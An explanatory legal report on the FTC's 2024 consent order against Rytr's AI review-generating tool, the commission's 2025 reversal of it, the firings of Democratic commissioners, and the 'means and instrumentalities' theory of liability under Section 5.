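# The FTC's Reversal of the Rytr Consent Order and Its Decision Not to Write AI Rules

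## The FTC's powers and the instructions it received on AI

On 22 December 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, cancelled its own order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate product reviews. The order was barely a year old. In January 2026 Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, the process of writing binding rules for a whole class of firms. These decisions matter because the FTC polices AI companies mainly through a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which Congress wrote long before the technology existed. In cancelling the Rytr order, the FTC took a narrower view of when a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers might do. Its decision not to write rules left companies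 to infer the limits from individual cases and official statements. *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, describes the Rytr decision as the FTC's first under a July 2025 White House directive to revisit past orders that burden AI.

### What Section 5 prohibits

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Up to five commissioners lead it, each nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three may belong to the same party (Godoy, 2026, *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*). The agency's staff investigate companies and argue cases, but the commissioners must vote to bring a case.

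The FTC brought the Rytr case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices ..." Deception and unfairness are separate violations, and the FTC can allege either one alone.

Deception is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect a consumer's choice, such as whether to buy. In 2016, for example, the FTC sued Volkswagen, alleging that it had advertised diesel cars as clean while fitting them with software that cheated emissions tests. Ordinary buyers could not have discovered the software, and the advertised cleanliness of the cars was plainly relevant to their decision to buy.

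Conduct can be unfair even without a misleading statement if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2016 a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for in-app purchases their children made without their consent. Many of the parents did not know such charges were possible, and omitting the consent step brought no benefit large enough to outweigh their losses.

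Section 5 covers almost any consumer business, and an AI company faces the same two tests as a discount shop. Godoy reports that during Mufarrige's time as bureau director, the FTC has accused Dollar General, Live Nation, Amazon and Uber of deception in lawsuits, and has investigated Priceline over hotel advertisements that it called misleading.

### How a case becomes an order

An FTC case usually starts with a private investigation. The staff can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels a company to hand over documents or answer questions. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands OpenAI and Anthropic received in October 2026 ran to more than 50 pages each. They asked for marketing materials, privacy policies and records of security incidents.

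If the staff conclude that the company broke the law, they can recommend a complaint. The commissioners may issue one if a majority has "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred. This is a low threshold, and the allegations in a complaint are unproven. The company can contest them before an administrative judge at the FTC or in federal court, depending on where the FTC brings the case.

Many companies instead settle by agreeing to a consent order, a binding FTC order that ends the case, usually without the company admitting the allegations. The commissioners first vote on whether to accept the proposed settlement. If they accept it, the FTC publishes it with the complaint and takes public comments for 30 days. The commissioners then vote on whether to make the order final. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC published Rytr's proposed settlement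 on 25 September 2024, and the commissioners held the final vote on 16 December.

Because Rytr settled, no judge ruled on whether its product violated Section 5. The commissioners who approved the order in 2024 and those who cancelled it in 2025 assessed the same complaint without a trial record. The later group could therefore reject the complaint's legal theory without contradicting any court's finding about Rytr.

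A final consent order increases a company's legal exposure even if its terms look mild. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty, but a company that breaks a final order can owe up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum the FTC set in January 2025. If the company keeps disobeying the order, each day counts as a new violation. FTC orders normally last 20 years. The largest penalty so far came in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order on users' privacy.

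An order binds the firm it names, while a rule binds every firm in a class. A policy statement explains how the agency interprets existing law but does not itself bind firms as a rule does.

### What the White House told the FTC to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a reset of federal priorities. It put American leadership in AI first, rescinded policies the administration regarded as barriers to innovation, and called for an AI Action Plan. The order did not mention the FTC.

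The AI Action Plan did. The White House released it on 23 July 2025, and the plan's section on accelerating innovation has a paragraph about the agency, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP reproduced in full. It contains two instructions:

- The FTC should review every investigation begun under the previous administration, to make sure that none advances "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation."
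- It should also go through all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. Where appropriate, it should "seek to modify or set-aside" those that place an undue burden on AI innovation.

The instruction on investigations goes back only to the Biden administration. The one on past orders has no such limit, so as written it covers settlements from any presidency. The phrase "seek to" probably reflects who can make the change. The FTC has to ask a court to alter an injunction, but the commissioners can reopen the agency's own orders, as they did with Rytr's.

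The paragraph does not specify when a burden on innovation becomes undue, which left much to the commissioners' judgment. Lawyers largely agreed on the direction of the change but had to guess at its extent. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) counted more than a dozen final orders, decrees and injunctions within the review. The law firm Reed Smith thought the instructions could change how the FTC handled deceptive marketing claims about AI. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order five months later, it promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI," which suggests that Reed Smith's concern about marketing cases had not come true by then.

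The paragraph's binding force is also debatable. The plan lists it among "Recommended Policy Actions," and a White House plan cannot amend the FTC Act. In the set-aside order, however, the commissioners wrote that the plan "requires" the review. Congress had let presidents remove FTC commissioners only for specified causes, which gave the commissioners some room to refuse White House directions. IAPP connected the FTC's appearance in the plan with Trump's effort to control such agencies, including his claim that he could fire commissioners at will. He had already acted on that claim when the plan came out.

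### How five commissioners became two

The commission approved the Rytr order in December 2024 by a 3–2 vote. Democrats Lina Khan (the chair), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya voted in favour, and Republicans Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

Trump made Ferguson chair in January 2025, and Khan left soon afterwards. On 18 March Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump alleged none of these. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Slaughter's termination letter said that her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities" and invoked the president's constitutional authority. Mark Meador, a Republican, joined in April. Holyoak left in November to become US attorney for Utah (Dayen, 2026, *Former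 Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC*).

That left Ferguson and Meador, who cancelled the Rytr order by a vote of 2-0. The FTC's rules allow this because a majority of the members in office is a quorum. Of the five people who had voted on the order a year earlier, only Ferguson took part.

The dismissals may have affected the result as well as the size of the vote. A new president can normally expect a 3-2 majority at the FTC after filling vacant seats. The commission had three Republicans from April to November 2025, enough to outvote two Democrats, but only two after Holyoak left. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been in office in December and voted as they did in 2024, the commission would have split 2-2 and the Rytr order would have stood. The Republicans could have avoided a tie by acting earlier or waiting for a replacement, so the reversal did not necessarily depend on the firings.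 The firings did ensure that no commissioner would write a dissent.

Slaughter sued to get her job back. A federal district judge ruled for her in July 2025, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had upheld limits on removing FTC commissioners. On 22 September the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep her out of office while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, and the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes her warning that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence." The FTC therefore set aside the Rytr order while the legality of the firings was still undecided.

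On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president had acted lawfully, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the Court held that Congress cannot protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from removal without cause, because such protection violates the separation of powers. The party limit on membership was a separate provision, and news reports still described it as the law in December 2026. It only caps the number of seats one party can hold, and does not oblige a president to nominate or keep anyone from the other party.

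It is less clear how much the ruling changes in practice. The law firm Weil said that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement and rulemaking priorities before the ruling, and that the old protection may mainly have given the party out of power a voice. The AI Action Plan is an example of White House influence, since it came almost a year before the ruling and the FTC still followed it. Curi reports that Ferguson has since also taken on a White House role as co-chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI.

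In early December 2026, Ferguson and Meador were still the only commissioners. In January, Trump had picked David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car-mat company WeatherTech, for Holyoak's old seat, but his nomination went unconfirmed for months and ended in November. Trump then nominated Mufarrige, Holyoak's former chief of staff, who had said there was no appetite for AI rules. If the Senate confirms him, Mufarrige will have a vote on whether to write any, and the commission will have three Republicans and no Democrats. Godoy reports that the administration wants him confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

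### Timeline

- 25 September 2024: The FTC published its complaint and proposed consent order against Rytr. The law firm Alston & Bird places the case within "Operation AI Comply," a group of AI enforcement actions.
- 16 December 2024: The commissioners made the order final by a vote of 3-2.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179.
- 18 March 2025: Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya.
- 23 July 2025: The White House released the AI Action Plan.
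- 22 September 2025: The Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while her case continued.
- 22 December 2025: The FTC set aside the Rytr order by a vote of 2-0.
- January 2026: Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking.
- 29 June 2026: The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.
- 1 July 2026: The FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It warned that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with certain state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.
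- 30 September 2026: The FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.
- 14 October 2026: The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- November 2026: Trump nominated Mufarrige to the commission.
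- 1 December 2026: Mufarrige was due before the Senate for his confirmation hearing.

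## What the FTC alleged against Rytr and what the 2024 order banned

Rytr sells access to a website that drafts text with generative AI. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, customers picked from 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts, story plots or Google search advertisements. The FTC objected to only one, "Testimonial & Review", which Rytr introduced in April 2021.

Rytr's free version included every use case but capped the amount of text. Customers could generate 100,000 characters for $9 a month or unlimited text for $29 a month. No plan covered reviews alone. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and the FTC did not estimate how much of that came from people who wanted reviews.

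### How the review tool worked

To get a review, a customer chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing", "critical" or "worried". They then typed in keywords, phrases or titles, set a level of creativity and asked for one, two or three versions. Rytr did not post the text anywhere, so customers had to copy it to a review site themselves.

In one session that the FTC described, a user typed "this product" in the name field and "dog shampoo" as the review's title. The software produced a review in which a "thrilled" dog owner said their pet smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of these details, so they could match a real buyer's experience only by chance.

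The FTC called details such as whether a dog shampoo reduces shedding "material" because shoppers may well care about them. It alleged that the reviews "would almost certainly be false" for the people who copied and published them.

Another of the FTC's samples is more damaging to Rytr. A user entered "this roofing company near me" and the title "called them for roof inspection". The software generated a review that left out the inspection and invented a narrator who was a roofer by trade and had used the company for over two years.

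However, the inputs for all four samples in the complaint contain similarly few details. The FTC gave no example of a customer who entered several true details about a purchase, so the samples show little about how the tool worked for someone trying to write an honest review.

### How much customers used it

The FTC took its usage figures from Rytr's own records. Since the feature's launch, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated over 1,000, and 630 had generated over 100. Even if each group includes the smaller ones, these customers generated at least 380,000 reviews between them. The FTC also described four heavy users:

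- One generated over 39,200 reviews for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022. That is about 1,265 a day, or one every 68 seconds around the clock.
- One generated over 83,000 reviews for various packing and moving services. The FTC did not say over what period.
- One generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in 13 named cities, including Seattle, Tucson and San Antonio, and hundreds more for unnamed ones.
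- One, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

No honest customer would need 83,000 reviews of moving services. The business email may be the most significant detail, because it suggests that a company was writing its own reviews. Rytr had both the email address and the usage data, but the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had connected the two.

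The complaint also has a large gap, because the FTC did not identify a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. Commissioners Holyoak and Ferguson both stressed this in their dissents, which the Federal Register (2024) printed alongside the proposed settlement. Some reviews probably did reach shoppers, since it is hard to see why anyone would generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods and publish none. But that is an inference, and the FTC might have been able to prove it. The FTC could quote some of the reviews word for word, so it could presumably have searched for them online, but it did not say whether it had tried.

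The FTC also left out the total number of subscribers, which makes it hard to tell how typical the heavy users were. Rytr's website said more than 8 million "content writers" trusted it, according to Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, but that advertising figure probably includes people who never paid. Rytr's revenue gives a more useful estimate. A customer on the unlimited plan paid at most $348 a year at the listed prices, so if all of the $3.8 million came from subscriptions, Rytr had at least 10,900 paying customers that year, and the 630 would be less than 6% of them. Most subscribers may therefore have used the review feature lightly or not at all, although the heavy users could still have produced most of the reviews.

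### The two charges

The FTC brought two counts against Rytr, both under Section 5. The first relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a firm violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The FTC alleged that Rytr had done this by supplying a tool that generated false reviews, but did not accuse Rytr of making a false statement to anyone.

The second count alleged an unfair practice. The FTC said the tool was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", so that shoppers would waste money on disappointing products and honest competitors would lose sales. Shoppers could not protect themselves because the reviews looked genuine, and the FTC saw no legitimate benefit to offset the harm.

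Both counts depended heavily on the FTC's claim that the review feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning little or none. The dissenters countered that an honest customer could use the output as a first draft.

The FTC did not charge Rytr under its more specific rule against fake reviews. That rule, issued about five weeks before the case, banned businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*.

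### What the order banned

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It also gave up its right to challenge the order in court and promised to comply from the day it signed the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibited Rytr from advertising, marketing, promoting, offering for sale or selling any "Review or Testimonial Generation Service". The order defined this as any service "dedicated to" producing consumer reviews or testimonials, or "advertised, promoted, or offered" for that purpose.

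This definition depended on a service's purpose and marketing, not on what it could write. Rytr could keep selling its email and blog tools even if customers could use them to write reviews, as long as it did not promote them for that use. But the ban had no exception for a safer review tool, such as one that required customers to describe their own experience or limited how many reviews they could generate. The definition also did not mention AI. When the FTC cancelled the order a year later, it described the ban as covering "AI-enabled" services, but under the original wording Rytr also could not have sold reviews written by people.

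The rest of the order dealt with compliance:

- **Notice:** Rytr had 10 days to send the FTC a sworn acknowledgment and to give copies of the order to its officers, managers and relevant staff. It then had to collect signed receipts from them.
- **Reports:** It owed the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year. It also had to report a bankruptcy filing, or a change in its contact details or relevant corporate structure, within 14 days.
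- **Records:** It had to create records of its revenue, staff, customer complaints and compliance throughout the order's life, and keep each one for five years.
- **Monitoring:** It had to answer written requests from the FTC within 10 days. FTC staff could also pose as customers to check on it.

The order was set to last 20 years, until December 2044, or longer if the FTC went to court over a violation. The one-year report was due on 16 December 2025, six days before the FTC cancelled the order.

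The order did not require Rytr to pay anything. Rytr had already stopped offering the review feature, according to Holyoak, who cited a visit to the company's website on 24 September 2024. Paul Lekas, the policy chief of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group that opposed the case, attributed the withdrawal to the FTC's action. In practice, the order therefore mainly barred Rytr from bringing the feature back and imposed two decades of paperwork, with the threat of civil penalties for any violation.

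### How Rytr differed from the rest of Operation AI Comply

The case against Rytr was one of five that the FTC announced together as Operation AI Comply. The FTC had filed one of the others, against FBA Machine, in June 2024.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Money involved | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the output matched a human lawyer's | $193,000 settlement | 5-0 |
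| Ascend Ecom | It falsely promised that AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops | At least $25 million in alleged losses | 5-0 |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It made false earnings claims for "AI-powered" shops and training | Up to $35,000 from each shop buyer | 5-0 |
| FBA Machine | It falsely guaranteed income from shops that used AI software | Over $15.9 million in alleged losses | 5-0 |
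| Rytr | It supplied a tool for generating fake reviews | No payment | 3-2 |

In the four unanimous cases, the alleged victims were the companies' own customers, who had paid for something that did not work as advertised. Rytr's customers apparently got what they paid for. The FTC wanted to protect shoppers who might read the reviews and had probably never heard of Rytr.

Lawyers and lobbyists immediately noticed that the Rytr case differed from the other four in the sweep. *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, placed the other four "squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition" and headed its discussion of the sweep "A Mix of the Routine and the Revolutionary". Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay complaint on the same day that he dissented from Rytr's, so he did not object to AI cases as such.

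The courts had also been more involved in some of the other cases. By the time the FTC announced the sweep, federal judges had temporarily halted the three online-shop schemes and put them under receivers.

### The public comments

The FTC took comments on the Rytr settlement until 4 November 2024 and replied to eight commenters. Four supported the case and four opposed it.

Consumer Reports (2024), the non-profit product-testing organisation, argued that the tool's design made deception overwhelmingly likely. To turn the output into an honest review, a customer would have to delete most of the invented details and add real ones, which would defeat the purpose of using the tool. It also found an archived Rytr page from May 2022 that promised a review in "four easy steps", none of which was editing. The page is useful evidence against the dissenters' view of the tool as a drafting aid, because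 it shows how Rytr presented the feature. But Consumer Reports went too far in saying that customers could not add their own details, since the form the FTC described included keywords and phrases.

Truth in Advertising pointed out that Rytr marketed itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, and argued that ordinary consumers had no financial reason to pay for help with honest reviews. The argument is somewhat weaker because Rytr had a free version and its subscription covered 42 other kinds of writing, but neither fact explains why a consumer would need thousands of reviews. The group added that the ban did not affect Rytr's other tools, including several for writing advertisements.

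Other supporters wanted a stricter order. In *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024), the Consumer Federation of America said that it and two allied groups wanted companies to restrict outputs when prompts were clearly meant for unlawful uses. For Rytr, that meant blocking prompts clearly written to produce reviews in bulk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for impact assessments and records of training data. The FTC (2024) refused these requests in its replies, considering the ban "appropriately broad" and the demands for assessments and training records beyond the scope of the case.

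The opponents were SIIA, the technology trade group TechNet, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an anonymous commenter. In its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), SIIA praised the other four cases in the sweep but asked the FTC to withdraw this one. It doubted that the review feature was any different from Rytr's other tools, since a customer could also use the email tool to write a fake review. TechNet had a similar concern about sellers of word processors and graphics editors, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*.

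Both sides tried the same experiment on ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Consumer Reports asked for ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington, and Lekas asked for five fictional reviews of a shop selling blue jeans. ChatGPT wrote them all, inventing details as Rytr's tool had done. Lekas concluded that the FTC's theory could apply to almost any chatbot. Consumer Reports thought ChatGPT's developers should take some precautions against fake reviews, but that precautions would have been less disruptive for Rytr. A general-purpose chatbot has many legitimate uses that restrictions might damage, and its developers cannot easily anticipate every abuse. Rytr had built a separate feature for one purpose, so it could have capped the number of reviews or watched for suspicious accounts without affecting its other products.

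That distinction could reasonably justify treating Rytr differently, but the FTC did not adopt it in its replies. It sent all four opponents the same answer, which repeated the usage figures and described the case as "narrowly focused on the facts". The FTC said it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law. It did not explain how many reviews were too many, or what safeguards would have kept Rytr within the law. It also did not address the fact that the complaint cited no posted review.

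The FTC made the order final on 16 December 2024 without changing its terms. It announced the decision two days later, according to the timeline in Truth in Advertising's *Rytr*.

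## When supplying a tool counts as deception

The FTC's deception charge was that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers, not that Rytr had deceived shoppers itself. Ferguson and Meador accepted the "means and instrumentalities" theory behind the charge when they cancelled the order, but they disagreed with the 2024 majority about what a supplier must say, build or know to be responsible for a customer's deception.

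### From wool labels to a general rule

The theory goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922). Winsted made underwear and sold it to shops in boxes with labels such as "Natural Merino" and "Gray Wool". None of the underwear was all wool, and some was only 10% wool. The FTC ordered the company to drop such labels unless they disclosed the other fibres.

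Winsted replied that it had not deceived the shops that bought from it, because people in the trade knew what the labels meant. It argued that it was not competing unfairly if a shopper misread a label or a sales assistant lied about it. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a person who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" is also a wrongdoer.

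Brandeis was describing a narrower situation than that phrase suggests. Winsted had written the labels, and the Court blamed the deception mainly on their wording rather than on dishonest shops. The case also concerned unfair competition with honest manufacturers, because Section 5 did not yet mention deceptive practices. Congress added them in 1938, as Judge Denman explained in *Lichtenstein et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952).

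Judges applied Brandeis's phrase to consumer cases. By 1963, one appeals court treated it as clear law that those who "put into the hands of others the means" to mislead the public violate Section 5 themselves. Taken literally, this rule would cover the maker of almost anything, so its limits are the most important part.

### Between direct deception and aiding and abetting

In an ordinary deception case, a firm makes the misleading statement itself, and the FTC need not prove that the firm meant to mislead. Someone who aids and abets makes no statement but knowingly helps a person who does. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000) lists the elements of aiding and abetting: another party's violation, the helper's actual knowledge of that violation and of the helper's own role in it, and substantial assistance. Means-and-instrumentalities liability falls between the two.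 The supplier of the tool may never deal with a consumer, but the law treats it as having committed its own violation, not as an accomplice.

This classification could decide whether the FTC has the power to bring a case. Section 5 does not mention aiding and abetting. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to let investors sue over aiding and abetting securities fraud under a statute that also did not mention it. Swindle warned that the ruling might also stop the FTC from bringing aiding-and-abetting cases.

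Swindle was dissenting from a settlement with Shell Oil, a case that shows how hard it is to decide when supplying a tool counts as deception. Shell sold an ingredient called VEKTRON to companies that made fuel additives. In its promotional material, Shell reported that after 5,000 miles on treated petrol, an engine had gained 32 feet, or two car lengths, in accelerating from 15 to 70 mph. Two customers, Castrol and Blue Coral/Slick 50, put the 32-foot claim on their own packaging. They had paid Shell to test their actual products, and in Swindle's view none of those tests had found a significant gain.

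*Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000) held Shell responsible because it had supplied the claims and actively encouraged its customers to repeat them. Swindle thought Shell was at most an aider and abettor, because the customers had made their own claims with some help from Shell, which had told them to make their own assessment. He called the packaging "a much closer question" than the advertisements, and hoped the FTC would not extend the theory to other suppliers of ingredients or to testing laboratories.

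Ferguson argued in the Rytr case that the doctrine "becomes less coherent the closer one looks" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). The FTC had recently called it a form of direct liability, distinct from aiding and abetting, but in 2008 it had told Congress that the doctrine was an alternative to aiding and abetting and a way to "reach secondary actors". Courts have also been inconsistent. The doctrine works like direct liability when the organiser of a pyramid scheme gives recruits false sales material to repeat, but judges have often called it aiding and abetting when a company supplies equipment for someone else's illegal lottery. Ferguson cited a 1945 ruling that supplying bingo equipment was enough for liability, even if the supplier took no part in its customers' games.

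The FTC's complaint did not clearly allege a misrepresentation attributable to Rytr, which direct liability requires, or what Rytr knew, which accomplice liability requires. The majority's best available argument was a third theory, that a product can be unlawful because of what its maker designed it to do.

### Deceptive material passed down a chain

The FTC's set-aside order recognises "at least three situations" in which the theory may apply. In one, a supplier gives deceptive marketing material to sellers, who use it on consumers. The order cites the case of Regina, a maker of floor polishers and vacuum cleaners.

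Regina gave retailers a "suggested list price" for each machine. Retailers printed it in newspaper advertisements beside their own price, which was usually lower, so the sale looked like a bargain. Regina knew that few retailers charged the list price, and it sometimes helped pay for the advertisements. In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Kalodner (1963) ruled that the FTC did not have to prove intent to deceive, and that it was "sufficient that deception is possible".

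The order that the court upheld was less strict than that sentence, because it applied only to list prices that Regina "knows or has reason to know" were above the usual retail price in the area. Regina later asked for the whole order to be set aside, but the FTC (1964) reopened it only to bring its terms into line with new guidance on deceptive pricing.

Ferguson and Meador saw no resemblance to Rytr, because the complaint did not allege that Rytr "itself created deceptive marketing material". That reasoning seems too hasty. Although Rytr's staff did not write the reviews, its customers contributed little to them. When a customer typed "dog shampoo", Rytr's software added the claim about a shinier coat. The FTC's complaint did allege, in its unfairness count, that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content".

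There are better reasons to distinguish the two companies. Regina chose its list prices and knew that they were inflated, whereas the complaint against Rytr did not allege that anyone there had chosen or even read the sentences its software produced. An inflated list price is also misleading as soon as a retailer prints it, but a generated review saying that a shampoo reduced a dog's shedding is false only if the person who posts it did not see that result. In her dissent, published in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Holyoak similarly found "no concrete allegation" that any of the drafts was itself false.

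### Products with an unlawful purpose

The set-aside order also recognises that a company can be liable for supplying a product that is "inherently deceptive". Its example is the punchboard, a board with small holes that each hide a slip of paper. A customer pays to punch out a slip, and a lucky number wins a prize. Shops used punchboards to sell goods, and for decades the FTC pursued the companies that made or distributed the boards.

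In the Eighth Circuit's *Gellman v. FTC* (1961), the supplier was a Minneapolis merchandise business that had printed 40,000 catalogues with two pages of punchboards. Both sides agreed that four customers would testify that they had each bought one board and, after it arrived, added the notice telling players what they could win. The supplier still lost, so a firm can be liable for a product that its customer has to complete. The comparison helps the 2024 majority, because a generated review also doesn't affect shoppers until a customer posts it.

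Punchboards are an odd example of an inherently deceptive product, since a punchboard need not mislead anyone. The FTC's examiner condemned the boards because selling goods by lottery was contrary to public policy, which made it an unfair practice. Ferguson's dissent had described the category more accurately, including both deceptive products and those with "no purpose apart from facilitating a Section 5 violation." The set-aside order left out the second group, which the 2024 majority needed for its case.

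Courts had also considered how exclusive the unlawful purpose must be. In *Hamilton Mfg. Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), a manufacturer challenged an order against selling boards that "may be used" to sell merchandise by lottery. Some of its boards were designed for that purpose and others were not. The FTC told the court that it would be "absurd and ridiculous" to apply the order to any device that someone could possibly use in a lottery. Judge Prettyman changed the order to cover boards "designed or intended to be used" in that way.

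Denman's court, the Ninth Circuit, struck out "or may be used" from a similar order in *Lichtenstein*, because the FTC had alleged that selling goods by lottery was the boards' "only" use. It made the same change to an order against another dealer in *Bork Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952). So the FTC disowned the idea that possible misuse is enough about 70 years before Ferguson accused it of adopting it. These cases depended on the purpose for which a company had designed or sold the product.

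That test does not easily settle the Rytr case. The company clearly designed the feature to write reviews, but writing a review is legal. In a reply to one commenter on the settlement, the FTC said the tool "by design" let users generate thousands of detailed reviews with almost no input. The majority was in effect arguing that a tool that invents customer experiences, as often as the user likes, is a tool for fake reviews regardless of how it is labeled.

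Ferguson and Meador answered that the complaint "itself acknowledges" a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft". They cited its seventh paragraph, but that paragraph is a single sentence alleging that the service generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". It does not mention drafts or editing. The idea of the tool as a drafting aid came from the two dissents and may be a good argument, but the majority never conceded it.

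### Suppliers who know or have reason to know

The remaining situation in the set-aside order is the most important for AI companies because it covers products that also have honest uses. A supplier is liable if it "knows, or has reason to know", that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. A supplier has reason to know (lawyers also call this constructive knowledge) if it has facts from which a reasonable firm would infer the unlawful use, even if nobody at the supplier drew that conclusion.

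The precedent is a dispute over clocks sold under the Waltham name. The original Waltham Watch Company, founded in Massachusetts in 1849, had stopped making clocks and, later, watches. A new company in Chicago acquired the name and licensed it to David Singer, a seller of German clocks, for 50 cents a clock, with a minimum of $50,000 a year. Singer's advertisements invited people to pay to become distributors for a "famous 109-year firm" that had no connection to his business.

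In *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), Waltham pointed out that its contract required Singer to submit advertisements for approval. Singer's wife testified that she and Singer mailed some in and went ahead if they heard nothing. Waltham's officers also received many complaints, but cancelled the licence only after the FTC brought its case. Judge Duffy wrote that the officers "could not sit back and ignore the complaints".

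Ferguson read the case as one in which knowledge turned an "otherwise neutral license agreement" into a means of deception. The judgment does not fully support that reading. Duffy stated the general rule without any knowledge requirement, and mentioned the complaints when rejecting Waltham's excuse about the contract. The licence was also not entirely neutral. The new company had never made a clock, though Ferguson called it a clockmaker, and it supplied a famous name that buyers would associate with a different firm. Swindle's Shell dissent had cited the same judgment as an example of a deceptive trade name on a product. The case shows that a supplier who knows about a customer's deception and does nothing can be liable. It gives weaker support to the claim that the FTC must always prove knowledge.

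Ferguson had other support for that claim. Under Section 5, courts hold a company liable for its marketing affiliates' deception only if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. Courts also require some knowledge before holding a company's officers personally liable. Earlier in 2024, the FTC had dropped a means-and-instrumentalities clause from its impersonation rule after commenters objected that the clause did not require knowledge. These examples make a knowledge requirement for products with honest uses look sensible and consistent with related law, even if *Waltham* does not establish one.

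How much the supplier must know is less clear. Ferguson first wrote that the supplier must know or have "reason to know", but he concluded that the government must show the defendant "knew" it was participating in someone else's violation. The commission itself used the broader standard in its set-aside order, which refers to "actual or constructive knowledge".

Ferguson and Meador said the usage records were the closest the complaint against Rytr came to alleging knowledge. But the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers were using the reviews to deceive people.

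### The 2024 majority's argument

The majority's case for the deception charge runs through several paragraphs of the complaint. In order, the steps are:

1. A firm that gives others the means to deceive consumers violates Section 5.
2. Rytr's tool produced detailed reviews with specific and often material claims that had no relation to what the customer had typed.
3. The reviews would therefore almost certainly be false for the people who copied and posted them.
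4. The tool could produce an unlimited number of them from minimal input, so its "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. It had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".
5. By supplying the tool, Rytr gave its subscribers the means to deceive.

Both sides accepted the general rule, and the sample reviews do contain invented details. The prediction that posted reviews would be false is weaker because it assumes that customers did not edit the drafts. The case against Rytr therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about legitimate use. If that claim is true, Rytr's tool resembles a punchboard, and the FTC does not need to show what Rytr knew about particular customers. Otherwise, the tool has both honest and dishonest uses, and it is hard to avoid requiring the FTC to prove knowledge.

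The complaint makes its claim about legitimate use in paragraph 14, which only the unfairness count includes. The deception count refers back to paragraphs 4 to 13. A judge might have let the FTC fix that, but it is a strange omission because the theory depended on this premise more than any other.

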